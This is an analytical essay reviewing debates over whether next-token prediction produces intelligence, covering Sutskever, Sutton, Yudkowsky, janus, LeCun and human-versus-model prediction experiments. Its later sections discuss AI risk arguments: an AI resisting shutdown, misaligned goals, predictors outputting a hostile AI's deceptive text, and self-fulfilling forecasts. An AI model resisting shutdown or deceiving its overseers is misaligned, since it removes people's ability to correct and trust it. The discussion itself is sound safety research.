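Neither method produces the imaginary person Sutskever described to Patel, who has "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". To imitate such a person, the network has to extend a trend beyond its data, and the training loss can't measure whether it has done so correctly, because no such person has written text to check against. Perfect prediction might even make this harder. When a web page claims to quote the wisest person who ever lived, an ordinary person usually made up the quotation, so the most accurate continuation is an ordinary person's idea of wisdom. Sutskever's proposal needs a network that generalizes in a helpful direction, which is different from predicting the web perfectly.

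Sutskever's earlier comments on chess also make the proposal look limited. He had told Greenberg that a GPT model, scaled up with no other changes, probably wouldn't beat the world chess champion unless somebody had uploaded a lot of very high-quality chess. If extrapolation worked well, one could ask the model for the moves of a player stronger than any in its data. His chess prediction is consistent with the proposal only if extrapolation doesn't go very far beyond the data, at least in chess. With the phrase "from the data of regular people", Sutskever identified the source of the raw material but left Patel's question about the insight itself mostly unanswered.

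### Hinton, Amodei and Wei

Other leading researchers made similar arguments, usually with a qualification that weakens them. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher and a coauthor of the 2011 paper, made one in CBS News's *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), soon after leaving Google. He called it "crazy" to say that a system isn't intelligent because it only predicts the next word, since one has to be "really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately".

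As proof, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer included warnings that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the colors might not match. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could reason through a simple problem, but it doesn't show that accurate prediction was responsible, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further after pretraining. Hinton made a weaker claim about reasoning than about understanding. He thought such systems "may well" reason better than people in five years.

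Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, gave the argument from variety in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Stories often contain problems like those in tests that psychologists give children. For example, Mary puts something in a room, Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking, and the next sentence depends on where Mary thinks it is. To predict text, a model has to solve problems like this as well as arithmetic problems. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, could be adapted to many other tasks with a little extra training, which convinced him that learning to model language was "halfway to everywhere".

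Amodei sounded even more certain in an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, where he recalled thinking in the GPT-2 days that next-word prediction was such a rich objective that it "absolutely has to work". He was more cautious with Patel, saying that nobody knew why scaling worked or could reliably predict when a given ability would appear. He called it "a little bit lucky" that predicting the next word brought so many other abilities, and added that there was no guarantee.

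Amodei said that if progress ever stopped, he would suspect the loss. In advanced programming, a few rare tokens matter far more than the rest, but training might mostly improve the model on whatever accounts for the most bits. Collobert and colleagues had feared this in 2011, though Amodei didn't expect it to happen. He was also optimistic because a model's probability for the correct answer to a sum can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it gets the sum right. The loss on that token falls from about 20 bits to 10, so training can improve an ability even while tests that only mark answers right or wrong show no change.

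Sutskever also excluded values, because he thought that learning to predict what comes next doesn't determine what a model should do or care about.

Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote that next-word prediction obviously forces a model to learn grammar and facts, and "perhaps even reasoning". He also thought that no skill would help a model predict certain tokens. For example, the word after "A transformer is a deep learning architecture, initially proposed in 2017, that" was "relies", and he marked predicting it as possibly an impossible task.

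Other tokens can be predicted, but only with a lot of computation. One of Wei's examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³/8. The next token is a single letter, but to choose it the model has to work out that the answer is 1,771,561. Wei proposes letting the model write out its reasoning first, which it can't do when it is predicting text that someone else wrote.

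### What people say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, rejected the idea that a language model builds a model of the world by imitating people. "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people," he said in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. In his view, such a system can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

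Patel replied that these models do predict the next token and adjust when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world responds to that output. He added that a model in use doesn't change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

That last point is fair for models whose parameters stay fixed after training, but not for pretraining, in which wrong predictions do change the model. The stronger part of Sutton's objection is that the model predicts what people write rather than what happens. Predicting the writing sometimes requires predicting the event. If a physics student drops a ball from two meters and records that it landed after 0.64 seconds, predicting the number means predicting how the ball fell. But people also write things that are false. A perfect predictor would expect a writer who believes that people use only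 a tenth of their brains to say so, though it would also need the correct fact to predict neuroscientists. And if nobody has ever tried a drug, text may offer clues about its effects, but someone has to run a trial to observe them.

The detective novel example fits Sutton's view. Predicting the last page tests whether a model can anticipate what an author has a detective say, in a story where the author decides what happened.

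Sutton also objected that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because the predictor does nothing to influence them. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so on his view even a perfect predictor wouldn't be intelligent. He therefore rejects the ideal version of the claim, but largely because of how he defines intelligence. A person could still give a perfect predictor a written problem and get an expert's answer.

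Patel pointed out that language models with further training had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but argued that mathematics is different because one can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas one has to learn how the physical world behaves. This distinction makes his objection more plausible but narrower, since much intellectual work is more like mathematics than like learning to walk.

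### Sutskever on the limits of pretraining

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In his second interview with Patel, he divided the history of AI since 2012 into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because more data and computing reliably gave better results. But the supply of data for pretraining is finite, and he didn't believe that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

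Sutskever's main worry was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug, watching it introduce a second one, and then getting the first bug back when he complained. He said models are like a more extreme version of a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He thought another student who practices for only 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career.

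Sutskever's position changed less between 2023 and 2025 than it might seem. In 2023 he told Patel that the data would run out and that the existing approach was quite likely not the final form of general intelligence. In 2025 he still described pretraining data as something like the whole world as people project it onto text, but he now questioned whether learning from it produces the kind of intelligence people have. He thought the slogan "pre-training gives AGI" (artificial general intelligence) had overshot the target. By that standard, he argued, a human isn't an AGI either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn.

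Next-token prediction rewards a model for already knowing whatever a text depends on, from case law to football scores. A bright 15-year-old would predict text badly but could still learn a new job far faster than the model. Sutskever's later view therefore matters for all three versions of the claim. It suggests that a low loss on everything people have written is in some ways more than human intelligence requires, and that a model might achieve it without the ability to learn that he had come to consider most important.

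### Training that does not imitate

The abilities of newer models can't settle the matter, because developers now rely less on prediction to train them. In the 2023 talk, Sutskever said that pretraining taught GPT-4 about the world, and that a second stage, which used human feedback and reinforcement learning, taught it how to behave but gave it no new knowledge. If he was right, most of what GPT-4 knew came from prediction.

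Reinforcement learning has since taken on a much larger role. As Sutskever explained it in 2025, a model takes perhaps thousands of steps to produce a solution to a problem, and training uses the solution's grade to adjust how the model chooses each step. Because the model doesn't have to match human text, it can get full reward for a proof that no person would have written, which next-token prediction would not reward. Sutskever had seen people say on Twitter that companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

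Amodei described the same arrangement in February 2026 in another interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that Anthropic was seeing similarly steady gains from reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. He listed pretraining as one of several objectives that can keep using more computing power, which makes prediction seem much less special than his remark that it "absolutely has to work" did. He also said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, though the models writing it were trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

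Prediction deserves some of the credit, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training can build on that, but if it would succeed once in a trillion, it will probably never receive a reward. Patel had made this point to Sutton, arguing that imitating people gives a model a good enough start to get some answers right. This fits Amodei's "halfway to everywhere", but it doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough for the rest.

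*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) reports an experiment close to Sutskever's own example, adapted from a detective board game in which players receive the evidence bit by bit and answer questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. This is much better than GPT-4's score in *True Detective*, although the puzzles and the people were different.

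About half of the improvement came gradually with successive releases. The other half came in a jump with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The clearest improvement in solving mysteries therefore coincided with training that isn't prediction. The gradual improvement can't be attributed to prediction alone either, because companies also train their ordinary chatbots after pretraining. The models did worse on the longer cases, which ran to about 4,000 words, while the novels in *DetectiveQA* have at least 100,000.

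## Yudkowsky and the use of the claim to argue for risk

Sutskever had suggested that a network trained on ordinary people's writing might go some way beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for many years that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, saw this possibility mainly as a danger. Gwern had warned that nobody knew what larger models would learn. Yudkowsky disputed the reassuring claim that a machine trained to imitate human text could not become smarter than people or very different from them.

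### Words as a record of thought

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists dozens of reasons to expect the first artificial general intelligence to be fatal. In MIRI's own copy, item 32, which is about text, includes the sentence "Words are not an AGI-complete data representation in its native style."

In this statement, "its" refers to human thought, and Yudkowsky meant that words reveal only part of the thinking behind them. He was not denying that language modeling is AI-complete, though the statement can sound that way. Someone who writes "the ice looked wrong, so I went around" doesn't record what looked wrong or how they noticed, so a machine can't copy that step from the text. He concluded that training a powerful system entirely to imitate human words is "hard and probably impossible", unless the system is powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". Such a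 system could work out the missing thoughts, but it would no longer be working as a copy of human thinking.

Bender and Koller had concluded that no system could learn from text what text leaves out. Yudkowsky thought a strong enough system could infer it, and this worried him. In his view, imitating human text produces either a weak system or a powerful one that isn't really an imitation, so nobody should count on imitation to make a powerful AI safe.

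The exception in item 32 is close to the ideal version of the claim, but it adds "inner intelligences", which is the less well supported part. A model needs some mechanism to infer what a writer has in mind, but that mechanism doesn't have to be a separate mind. OpenAI's sentiment neuron, for example, was a single unit that inferred a reviewer's mood. Item 32 doesn't explain why better inference would eventually require anything like a mind inside the model.

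In item 33, Yudkowsky adds that an AI's thinking will be "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and that this was very likely true of GPT-3 already. He had no evidence from inside GPT-3 to support this because, as he said, nobody knew what it was thinking. Later findings about Claude are mixed. It counts characters by rotating curves in six dimensions, which is nothing like what a person does, but it also chooses a rhyme before writing the line, as a person does.

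### The predictor and its characters

Three months later, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the same subject in *Simulators* (2022). In the essay, janus considered what a model like GPT-3 would become if its loss kept falling. In the limit, janus reasoned, the model would have to predict every pattern that language records, including common sense and planning, and it would pass the Turing test. But janus allowed that real models might never reach this "AGI-complete limit", because some of the necessary predictions might be too hard for current methods to learn at any scale, or text might not contain enough information.

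janus argued that a system trained on examples of behavior could do better than the best example, which many people had assumed was impossible. The true upper bound, janus wrote, is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", or roughly what all the examples together reveal about what leads to what. Suppose that thousands of tourists in a city write down the streets they take and how long each trip lasts, but none of them finds the fastest route from the station to the museum. A model that has learned how the streets connect could still predict the rest of a diary that begins "I took the fastest route there is". janus's own example was the Decision Transformer, a model that could produce successful sequences of actions after training on random ones.

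Writers often give the outcome before the details, so ordinary text can work like these diaries. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later posts suggested training a model on chess games with the winner's name at the top. The commenter thought that with a good enough predictor, the heading "White wins" would produce superhuman play. Another commenter doubted this, because the model would still be predicting games between humans.

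A simple calculation supports the doubter. Suppose that in some position people choose move A 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose move B 10% of the time and win 90% of those. They then played B in 0.09/(0.45 + 0.09), or about 17%, of the games they won. With the heading, a perfect predictor chooses the better move somewhat more often than people do, but it still usually plays A, because most games that people win are ordinary human games. To get superhuman play, one would have to describe a game unlike any in the data and hope that the model extrapolates well. Sutskever had doubted that such extrapolation would work in chess.

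### "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators"

In April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, Yudkowsky made his best-known argument on the subject in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked whether predicting all the text on the internet requires no more than human intelligence, or no more than the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A predictor that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over all the primes of that length, so its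 log loss is about 1,000 bits, compared with almost zero for a predictor that can. Predicting a text can therefore take far more ability than writing it. The same is true of a list of hashes, each followed by the input that produced it.

In other examples, the writer learns the answer by observing the world. Scientists write the results section of a paper after they have done the experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate the results. A journalist reports what happened yesterday, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

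Yudkowsky also argued that people make errors without meaning to, but a predictor has to anticipate which error a particular person is about to make. He compared the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. By the same argument, Mahoney's ideal machine might need the right answer to a multiplication problem to predict how often people reach it, even though its own answers would be no more accurate than a person's.

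In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people may spend hours or days on a text, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers, which he guessed might amount to 200 consecutive steps. A person can take an hour to write a rap battle, but the training loss rewards a model for predicting it on the fly. This example is less convincing than the one about primes, because a model also makes a pass for every earlier token and can reuse the results, and predicting a polished line doesn't necessarily require repeating all the work that went into it. One reader also pointed out that people can rap on the fly.

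For his last example, Yudkowsky imagined asking someone to make up random words and hearing "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Making up "mongo" takes no effort, but a mind that gave it a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words and reading the speaker's entire social media history would be extraordinary. He added that GPT models were not at this level yet.

He drew three conclusions:

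1. The task of predicting text doesn't cap out at human ability.
2. It is "naked mathematical truth" that this task is harder than being an actual human.
3. Because the task is both different and harder, it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as people do.

The list of primes is enough to establish the first conclusion. That conclusion goes further than the ideal version of the claim, since perfect prediction would require abilities that no person has.

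### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted the first conclusion but argued that the second rests on an invalid comparison. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson. That work requires a brain to model what enormous numbers of particle collisions will look like after a complicated set of detectors and computers has processed them. Kulveit argued that perfectly predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet.

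The comparison makes sense only if one says how well each task has to be done. Predicting one's own vision well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but Kulveit found that comparison uninformative. It is much less clear whether living as a human is harder than predicting text as well as GPT-4, since humans and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

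Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who said that training on human text can't make an AI smarter than the text. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks people evolved to do, and said he hadn't meant that it was. Another reader described skilled Google engineers who had held the view Yudkowsky was answering. They thought that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is human-level, and they changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

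The argument resumed when forum members later reviewed the post. One defender read the disputed sentence as saying that the task leaves room to do better than a human, and added that this is true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Under this reading, the second conclusion is true but no different from the first.

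The third conclusion then has less support. Room for improvement above human level doesn't determine how a model thinks at the level it reaches. Kulveit argued that how a model thinks depends on its limits, such as its computing power and design. Predicting a systematic human error may often take the least computation if the model copies the process that leads people to it.

Another commenter, who did expect models to think very differently from people, proposed comparing two ways of getting a model to predict how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reusing human ways of thinking. Models have since gained a great deal from writing out their reasoning, which suggests that they do reuse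 human steps, at least in the text they write, though it is little evidence of how they produce each step.

### Does real training come close?

Some readers asked why the difficulty of perfect prediction mattered. One saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever get that good with a realistic amount of computing and text, and thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they could. The commenter who proposed the test used the analogy of a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but securely encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time isn't impressive.

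Yudkowsky's defenders answered that an AI doesn't have to reverse hashes to be dangerous, and that his argument only needs training to keep rewarding improvement past the human level. That is a fair defense of the first conclusion, but the size of the reward still matters. As nostalgebraist had pointed out, the abilities people care about might depend on a last small reduction in loss that no affordable model achieves. The argument from primes refutes the supposed ceiling at the human level, but it isn't evidence for the practical version of the claim because it doesn't show whether affordable models can gain those abilities.

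By 2024 one reviewer of the post called the whole question academic, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text.

### LeCun's accumulating errors

Yann LeCun had a different objection. Language models are "autoregressive", which means that they produce a token, add it to the text, and use the longer text to produce the next one. LeCun (2023) argued in slides for a July talk at MIT that such models "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

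$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training lowers e, but halving it only doubles the length at which answers fall apart.

A commenter called Razied had already used the argument in reply to Yudkowsky. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token from training text, but in use it predicts from its own output. If a model analyzing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, its later predictions build on that error and drift further from anything a chess book would contain. A system could therefore be "extremely superhuman" at predicting the next token and still be unable to write a long, coherent text. The argument doesn't affect the ideal version of the claim, because a perfect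 predictor has exactly the right probabilities and so generates text that is statistically identical to real text at any length.

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of an error, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Gwern disputed the last assumption in a reply collected in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. When a model writes out its reasoning, it sometimes gives a wrong answer and then corrects it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Suppose a model on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. The chance that it is on track then levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text gets.

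Razied then separated two claims. The first, which Gwern's reply addressed, was that factual errors can only accumulate. The second was that a model's output as a whole becomes less and less like real text. If the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by an average of 0.01 bits per token, the difference adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens and 1,000 bits over 100,000. The mathematics is right, but text can be statistically unusual and still make sense. An author who uses many semicolons drifts away from the average writer in the same way. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* similarly argues that the aim is for each step to follow sensibly, as it would for a new individual rather than a clone.

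Razied also retested the chess example with GPT-4. It played about two dozen legal and decent moves, many more than its predecessor, before it lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves. By then, Razied was less convinced that language models were doomed.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenged the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens, and replace LeCun's formula with

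$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where k is the number of key tokens and the error rate on the rest is close to zero. With 90 key tokens in 1,000 and a 1% error rate on each, the chance of a fully correct text is about 40% instead of 0.004%. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance still falls exponentially, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by supposing that k grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

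Their better evidence shows that a wrong step doesn't ruin the answer if the system can drop it and try another. On a puzzle that requires making 24 from four numbers, GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% to 74% when a program let it explore several lines of reasoning.

According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independent errors are a strong assumption. He still presented the same argument at New York University in September 2025, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports. Newer defenses keep the disputed premise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures errors so that later tokens can never correct an earlier error, which is reasonable if every token counts but not if a reader only cares about the final answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*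 (2026) also describes early errors as the main structural weakness of these models, because a model can't roll them back by itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people actually run.

The argument that errors accumulate mostly doesn't hold for current systems. Models that write long chains of reasoning do much better than models that answer at once, but they would do worse if errors only accumulated. Razied's narrower point may still hold, since it was about systems trained purely to imitate. A model trained only on finished human text has had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning provides that practice.

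One participant in the discussion found LeCun's argument comforting, because if a model needs people to keep it on track, nobody has to worry about a copy on a rented server doing a thousand years of research in a week. Another asked whether the model needs people or only some contact with the outside world, such as the result of running a program. Such feedback has often been enough to keep later systems on track.

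### From ability to danger

Even if training does produce superhuman prediction, a machine that only outputs probabilities isn't obviously a threat. To conclude that it is dangerous, one must also believe that its abilities will serve some goal, that this goal will conflict with what people want, and that people won't be able to notice and correct the conflict in time. "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" doesn't argue for any of these claims, but Yudkowsky had already argued for them in *AGI ruin*.

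Yudkowsky argued that training a system to score well on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal. He acknowledged that his evidence was a single case, human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who invented contraception. He also thought that abilities would extend to new situations more reliably than good aims would. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, he reasoned, but nothing similar corrects a bad aim that happens to produce good behavior during training. He expected almost any goal to give a system a reason to resist being switched off, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". These arguments would apply to any powerful AI that pursues goals.

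It isn't clear that the arguments for risk apply to a pure predictor. In *Simulators*, janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern people with all sorts of aims but have no aims themselves. A model can predict what a saint or a murderer would write, and getting better at prediction doesn't make it more like either. It also has no obvious reason to manipulate the world to make text easier to predict. During pretraining it never acts on its predictions, so training can't reward it for their consequences.

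In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrated this with a manuscript held at Oxford. A person whose job was to predict its text might call the librarian and ask, but GPT wouldn't, even if it could explain how to make the call. Alexander thought such a system could still be dangerous in two ways. Developers might train it to play one character all the time, as they did with ChatGPT, and that character could have bad goals. Or a user might ask for the best way to get paperclips, and to answer, the model might have to simulate something that cares only about paperclips.

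*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a third route, which doesn't involve a character. In its example, a model comes up with a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model, and training then strengthens whatever computation produced it. Over several rounds, this could favor computations that make the world's writing more like the model's own output. Training a model to predict text can therefore reward influence on the world, though the effect could be weak, and producing a popular explanation is very different from planning to take power.

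### Predicting people on purpose

Some safety researchers concluded that if a predictor has no goals of its own, people might be able to use it safely. A 2019 forum post had already suggested having a successor to GPT-2 simulate AI safety researchers. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worked out this idea in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

"Conditioning Predictive Models" starts from a version of the AI-completeness claim. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a very good language model has to model the world around writers as well as the writers themselves. The paper compares the training data to the view from a camera, from which the model infers what the world must be like. A prompt acts as a particular observation from the camera, and the model predicts what comes next. The paper proposes describing a situation in which people have done excellent safety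 research and having the model predict what they wrote.

The wording of a prompt affects what kind of document the model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, which is probably how a real article with that title would begin. When they labeled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution, though neither text solved the problem.

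"Conditioning Predictive Models" focuses on a danger that comes from accurate prediction itself. In 1990 a brilliant game of chess was almost certainly played by people, but in 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a computer. Similarly, the better the research a prompt asks for, the more likely the model is to infer that an AI wrote it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving alignment this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile AI already existing and publishing a convincing fake. If the prompt says that a solution has appeared, the fake is ten times as likely as the real thing, so the model will usually output its prediction of what a hostile AI would write. This could be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as a human expert who is trying hard to deceive can do harm.

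This makes the plan partly circular. Predicting the future is fairly safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely. In the paper's words, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". Hubinger and colleagues look for ways around this, such as describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or training only on text from before AI writing was common. None of these is certain to work. Even if developers removed all AI-written text from the training data, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

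A second problem is that predictions can influence what they predict. If traders act on a model's forecast that a stock will fall, their selling may make it fall. A model that accounted for this effect could output whichever forecast would make itself come true, and the most predictable outcomes aren't generally the best ones for people.

Hubinger and colleagues still considered careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. They thought it would stop being safe somewhere around the best that any group of people could achieve without AI, because beyond that point the model would almost have to predict an AI. They accepted Yudkowsky's argument that prediction is not capped at human ability, but proposed that users ask only for work below that point.

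The proposal also requires the finished model to still be a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on human feedback might only change which text a model predicts, much as a prompt does, but they listed this as an open question. Developers have since come to use much more reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to assume that a finished model only predicts what people would write.

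## Prediction scores as a measure of intelligence, 2022–2026

Yudkowsky and Kulveit disagreed about how far prediction could take a model beyond human abilities. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tried to answer a simpler question, whether models already predict text better than people do. They gave people and models the same kind of web pages to predict.

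They first looked at the existing estimates of human perplexity and trusted none of them. One estimate, 12, which Gwern had also used, came from an experiment in which people rated sentences on a scale from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human" and made no predictions. The experimenters fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some language models, the best of them a small recurrent network, and extrapolated it a long way to get a "human" perplexity.

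### People against models

In the first experiment, 60 people played an online game for $30 an hour. They were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab that ran the study, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Each player worked through a passage from OpenWebText, a public collection modeled on GPT-2's training text. The player guessed the next token and saw the right answer before guessing the one after it.

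The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player.

The players who scored 29% had a harder task than Shannon's wife, who reached 80%. They had to pick a whole token from a list of about 50,000, while she guessed letters, most of which are easy once a word has begun.

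First guesses don't reveal how confident the guesser was, and the loss depends on confidence. The second experiment was an attempt to measure it. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, but a person can compare two tokens and judge how much likelier one is than the other. Let y be the token that really came next, and let h(x) be the probability a person gives to token x. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

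$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

Suppose "Roses are" could only continue with "red", "white" or "thorny", and someone thinks "white" and "thorny" are each half as likely as "red". The likelihoods relative to "red" are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the person's implied probability for "red" is 1/2.

With a real vocabulary, this would still take 50,000 questions per passage. The researchers had GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, pick a handful of alternatives instead, and corrected for its preferences:

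$$h(y) \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h(x_i)/h(y)}{g(x_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here n is the number of alternatives and g(x) is the probability GPT-2-small assigns to x. A token that GPT-2-small rarely picks counts heavily when it appears, because it represents many others that didn't appear.

Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. In each comparison, a player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2-small. The player chose one of 11 confidence levels, from 1% to 99%. Someone familiar with GPT-2's typical output might have used that knowledge to spot the fake, so the researchers devised a scoring rule under which the best strategy was to ignore where the candidates came from.

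The researchers put language models through the same procedure. In both experiments, they concluded, people predicted worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

The perplexity result is the less reliable of the two. Shlegeris and colleagues admit that some players found the scoring hard to follow, and that part of the human score probably reflects people being bad at stating probabilities rather than bad at language. The calculation also treats all players as if they shared one set of probabilities. However, the method tends to overstate any predictor's performance, by up to half a bit per token in the researchers' tests, and the gap between people and models was much larger.

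Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character was too wide to settle the question. At 4.5 characters per token, it corresponds to a perplexity between about 6 and 58, and three models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters scored between 12 and 29 on similar text.

### Did the contest favor the machines?

The people whom programs have beaten at Go had trained for years and were the best of a very large number of players. Nobody has trained like that to predict tokens. In the first experiment, seven players made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right. Shlegeris and colleagues say that some people might beat models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones. Their view is plausible, but five hours is too little practice to show where people would stop improving.

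Tokens are also awkward for people because they often split words in odd places, while a model has seen billions of examples of where the splits fall. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. That may be because the splits had confused people, or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. After running this check for reviewers, Roger thought the first version of the paper had slightly overstated its results, and he became less sure about the comparison with GPT-2-small. He was still confident that even the smallest models in practical use predict tokens much better than people do.

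This counts against the human-level version of the claim, because the models that beat people here were plainly weaker than people at most tasks. GPT-2 couldn't keep count of a few trophies, and GPT-Neo-125M is even smaller than the version of GPT-2 that failed at this. Unless trained players would do far better than these players did, a machine can match the average human loss without coming anywhere near human intelligence.

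Shlegeris and colleagues explain the result by the difference between writing and predicting. A cook who has written "Add two cups of" needs only one sensible next word, while a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to flour, sugar, milk, stock and rice. A predictor also benefits from knowing more facts than anyone could remember, and from clues unrelated to making sense, such as the spelling habits of a particular website.

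One reader objected that this makes next-token prediction the wrong test. Engineers might train a robot to play tennis by having it predict an expert's next muscle movement, but most people would call the robot human-level when it plays as well as a person, not when it predicts the movements better. By the same reasoning, a language model would reach human level when readers can't tell its long texts from a person's. Another reader replied that people are by definition perfect at producing what people produce, so no machine could do better. That makes this a poor test of superhuman ability, but it can still show whether a machine has caught up with people. Using this test means returning to Mahoney's judge and giving up the idea that a benchmark's average loss can replace the judge.

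### Too good to explain reading

Language models' lead over people in predicting words has become a practical problem for psychologists. People read predictable words faster, so researchers use a model's surprisal for each word to estimate how long readers will spend on it. They measure the actual times by tracking eye movements or having readers press a key to reveal each word.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship reversed from around 2022, and they reproduced the pattern with both kinds of measurement. Newer models fit human reading worse because they predict text better than readers do.

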